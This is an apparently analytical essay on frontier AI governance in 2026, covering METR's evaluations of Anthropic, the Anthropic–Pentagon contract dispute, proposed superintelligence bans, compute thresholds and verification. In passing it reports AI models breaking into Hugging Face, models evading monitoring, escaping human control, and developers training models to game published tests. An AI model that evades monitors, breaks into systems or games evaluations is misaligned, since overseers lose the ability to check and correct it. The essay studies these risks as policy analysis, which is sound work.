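The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be a better source than the companies' own announcements.

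In the United States, much of the detailed outside checking happens by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally at the time. For the October review of Anthropic's report, METR worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but made no redactions. METR concluded from examples missing from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

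According to Akinai (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it would open up further by giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic will have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

METR published two more documents three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found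 most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Chemical inspections also raised concerns about trade secrets, but governments agreed in a treaty what inspectors could see, and companies knew the rules before inspections began. In frontier AI, the company under inspection decides what the public may read.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company because it is too small, its staff are too close to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

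Gyges is right about authority but less persuasive on independence, since METR has published several judgments that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Giving evaluators a legal right of access, with rules on what a company may redact, would answer most of his objection without replacing them.

### What happens to a developer that fails

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict the model's sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

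These penalties work only if officials can find the developer and the developer wants to keep its market. They don't work against a foreign army that has downloaded a model. Officials could fine the developer for careless testing, but the downloaded copies would keep running. Anyone who has the weights can also train the safeguards out of the model, and the developer's test results then no longer apply to the altered version.

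### Whether standards get better with use

Supporters of standards can accept all this and reply that engineers rarely had good tests at the beginning, and that once they can measure a failure, they can usually reduce it. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

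Checking has also improved. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. By October, the evaluators had moved from reading reports to working inside the company. A prohibition would not have produced this practice, because there would have been no reason to refine tests for systems that no one was allowed to build.

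The reply is convincing for failures that people have already identified. Chen and colleagues put that condition in their title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, and METR was concerned about failures its methods might miss. Developers can also train a model specifically to pass a published test. Training a model until it passes Gray Swan's 25 scenarios will lower its score, but a buyer then needs new scenarios to find out whether the model has become more honest.

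Another reply is to test the product instead of the model. A drone built around a general model has a stated purpose, so reviewers can limit its targets and test-fly it over farmland without testing the model's unrelated abilities. Directive 3000.09 would also require senior approval if the drone selected and engaged targets by itself.

This is the best answer to the problem of purpose, at least for weapons. It works less well when an officer asks a general model on an office computer to rank 40 possible targets in a morning. There is no drone to test, a person makes the final choice, and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons don't apply. The product also changes whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, and the contractor may learn little about what changed.

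### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The most public dispute of 2026 over limits on military AI was about a contract, not a treaty or a test. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The usage policy permitted work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

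The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January Hegseth ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, a claim engineers could test. He also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem only lawmakers could resolve.

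At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In March the Pentagon formally applied the label and began removing Claude from its systems.

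The government's case does not require Anthropic to have meant harm. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical tool endangers operations, whatever its motives. An officer would want to know beforehand if planning software might refuse a task halfway through a mission. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch, left military decisions to the Pentagon, and would help the department move to another supplier.

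The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a danger, and that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

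On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson objected that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

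On the majority's reading, a supplier that retrained its model to refuse more requests in order to meet a safety standard might also be a supply chain risk, although no court has considered such a case.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

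Whether Claude could choose targets reliably, the one question an engineering standard could have answered, played almost no part in either ruling. The "all lawful uses" clause makes a supplier's limits depend entirely on the law. If the United States joined a treaty banning weapons that hunt people, the clause would rule out building such a weapon with Claude. Without that treaty, the remaining checks on a weapon that used Claude would be the law of war and the Pentagon's own directive, which the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite while both cases were in court.

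## What a ban on some frontier AI would require

No treaty bans building an AI model on the grounds that it would be too capable. People have proposed such bans, mostly in open letters, essays and researchers' drafts. The proposals range from a halt to all work on superintelligence to a rule about who may order a nuclear launch.

### From superintelligence to launch orders

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signers, and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000.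 They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who disagree on most other political issues. The signers' concerns range from lost jobs to human extinction.

A commenter under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But it is easy for voters to support a ban in a poll before they learn what they would have to give up.

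Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the industry's best-known opponent of a halt, but he also wants strict rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. A halt would badly hurt Anthropic, which is a reason to examine his arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

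He would slow development instead of stopping it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. The pause is meant to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors, from moving faster than people can check the new systems. On the same day, November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

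David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry's leaders write to suit themselves. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits, but the many companies building small custom models cannot. He is right about the costs, but a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare those companies, at least at first.

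Bans on specific uses of AI have the fewest opponents. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Senate committee's bill would write a similar rule into American law. Nuclear powers give up little by accepting this, since none of them wants software to start a war by mistake. The rule is harder to apply when the human relies on AI advice. If an AI system warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a response, a human still decides, but with about as much independence as an operator who approves every strike a drone recommends.

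### Purpose, capability or computing power

A ban on a kind of model needs a definition, and drafters have three main candidates:

| Definition by | When officials can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | When someone starts building or using the system | Nobody intends the failure people fear most |
| Capability | Mostly after training | Tests are unreliable, and the model already exists |
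| Training compute | Before training starts | The same number of operations buys more ability every year |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion defines a weapon by its intended use. This works for poison because poisoners intend harm, and it would also work for launch orders or drones that hunt people. But a company that lost control of a superintelligence would probably have been trying to cure cancer or sell software, so a ban based on purpose would not have applied to it.

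Defining the banned systems by capability comes closest to what the signers of the 2025 statement fear. But a ban on development has to apply before a model exists, and developers learn most of what a model can do after they train it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research have also become harder to measure. A limit on recursive self-improvement would depend on measuring those abilities.

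In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which developers could measure early. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

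Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. His figures show how much this stage adds. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

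A limit on loss alone would therefore push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with measures of their ability to evade monitoring and of the share of AI research that AI does. Companies would find this combination harder to game, but governments would have more to argue about, and a treaty needs a limit that inspectors from rival countries would apply in the same way.

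### What sixfold efficiency does to a compute limit

Compute is the total number of additions and multiplications a computer performs to train a model. A company knows roughly what that number will be before training starts, so regulators already use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

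But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that improvement at about sixfold a year. A 2024 estimate was closer to threefold. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later.

The last column of the table gives the number of chips that could do the work in 90 days. It assumes Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, running at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

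| Years from now | Operations, if efficiency triples yearly | Operations, if it rises sixfold yearly | Chips needed, sixfold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 900 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 150 |

A fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. A developer that obeyed a cap of 10²⁶ operations for two years could still train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to train today. To keep AI abilities at their present level, governments would have to cut the cap sixfold every year. By the third year it would restrict training runs on 150 chips, which many universities and small companies can afford, so Sacks's complaint would then be fair.

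A ban might also slow the efficiency gains, because researchers find many of them by running large experiments. But AI systems now do a growing share of that research, and they can use the permitted computers to keep looking for improvements. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The limits in force may already be too high. On December 4 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and had already left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower figure to burden Anthropic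 more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently, which partly answers the charge of regulatory capture.

Most plans for an international pause also depend on compute limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for these plans. One of them, Plan A, would publish every improvement in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every computer cluster large enough to use it. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most but not all of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, and that the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as might any model dangerous enough to ban. His reply is reasonable for now, but by the arithmetic above it would hold for only a year or two.

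### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a training run at today's scale. With cooling, 32,000 chips draw roughly 45 megawatts, so the site needs its own substation, and satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, so proposals for monitoring usually start with a register of chips from the factory onward. Some add a built-in feature that confirms the chip's location, and inspections to check that registered chips are where their owners say they are.

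A run on 900 chips needs a little over one megawatt and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data center or a warehouse. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Even the low figure is more than ten times the number of chips in the table's two-year row.

Copied weights are even harder to find. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Someone who stole them could run the model on about 25 H100 chips, since each holds 80 gigabytes. A limit on training compute would not prevent this, because the model has already been trained.

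Checking companies that cooperate is easier. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a detailed method in which each company would log the hours and type of work for every job on its chips, then publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown, and serving customers takes up 51%.

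Dean and Larsen concede that companies determined to cheat could get around the basic version. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% might really be using 26%, which would still be a large cut.

Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as work on capabilities. A team that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much than too little. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave the company no compute for safety research.

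As with the logs for autonomous weapons, auditors cannot know whether the list is complete. The method suits a slowdown among known companies under one government's law, but enforcing a treaty would also require finding undeclared projects.

### Responding in time

After inspectors caught Syria violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, the other parties took years to suspend any of its rights. A ban on superintelligence would need much faster enforcement, because a training run lasts a few months and anyone with access to the resulting model can copy it in an afternoon.

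A government could enforce a ban within its own country by cutting off power, seizing chips or revoking licenses. Against another state, the mildest serious option is to stop selling it chips, which works slowly because the chips that state already has keep running. The most extreme proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Neither the United States nor China could credibly threaten the other with such a strike without risking the kind of catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

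Fear of the technology might partly replace enforcement. In the game about a weapons ban, a state got 5 for cheating undetected on an honest rival and 3 for complying. Suppose that a secret superintelligence project has a chance *p* of ending in a disaster that gives everyone, including the cheat, a payoff of −20. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is less than 3 if *p* is above 8%. Leaders who believed the risk was that high would comply without any inspectors, as long as they expected the rival to comply too. If they expected the rival to cheat, they would gain less from restraint because they would face the danger either way.

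So whether Chinese and American leaders believe in the danger matters almost as much as whether inspectors can find a data center.

### Beijing, Washington and Paris

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle. China had proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in 2025. The party is careful about printing such warnings in *Qiushi*, but the essay is not a negotiating position, and none of these steps amounts to support for a ban.

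The American government prefers voluntary arrangements. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

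Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But after his summit with Xi, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is much more limited than inspections, but the two governments would need one to run any agreement.

Other governments have called for stronger controls. In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would have much of what a ban needs, although the leaders asked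 only for states to meet when a threshold is crossed, not for a halt. Turkey signed the call but resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons two months later.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies as signers. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting.

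The declaration forbids nothing. Its signers accept safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, which would leave each government to judge its own companies, much as it reviews its own weapons. Developers promise a means of shutting down models "within their control", which excludes stolen or downloaded copies, and promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

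On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A binding ban by that deadline is very unlikely, since the talks on autonomous weapons took more than ten years to reach a mandate to write an instrument.

A ban would not need every country to join, however. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15%. An agreement between those two, joined by the countries that supply the chips and the machines to make them, could cover most of the relevant computing power today. But a single outsider with enough chips could defeat a ban on superintelligence, whereas a state outside the Ottawa treaty on landmines harms mainly the places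 where it lays mines. As the number of chips needed falls from 32,000 toward 900, more countries will have enough, so the ban would be easiest to agree on now and would need more members every year.

### When there may be no second attempt

Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence differs from everything engineers have made safe by trial and error. The Patriot shootdowns killed three people, but investigators could then work out what had gone wrong. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no chance to investigate or build a safer version. Testers could not show in advance that it was safe, either. Showing that a failure has less than a 1% chance takes about 300 trials without one, and nobody can run 300 superintelligences to see whether any escape control.

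Defenders of standards can answer that smaller accidents will come before larger ones. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and companies and regulators learned from it. But if METR is right that today's models are low-risk mainly because their abilities are limited, their good behavior is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

A serious objection to a ban is that it stops only the developers who obey it, so the first superintelligence might come from a secret project with less money, fewer checks and more reason to hurry. In a hypothetical case where open development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a successful secret project carries 30%, a ban lowers the risk only if a secret project has less than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. With a 10% chance of success, the overall risk falls to 3%, and with a 50% chance it rises to 15%. This calculation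 leaves out any risk that remains when the ban ends, and the chance of secret success grows each year as training gets cheaper.

Delay is also harmful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Each year of a ban might lead to more deaths like his. A ban would also give governments close control over the world's large computers, and some governments would abuse that control.

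The figures support a temporary ban that starts soon rather than a permanent one, provided that researchers use the time to find better ways of checking models. They could do much of that work on models below the ban's threshold. If researchers made no progress while training grew cheaper, governments would face the same danger and more parties would be able to cheat.

Much then depends on Amodei's third reason for opposing a halt, that people can build superintelligence safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Supporters of a ban want governments to make that decision for every company at once, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.
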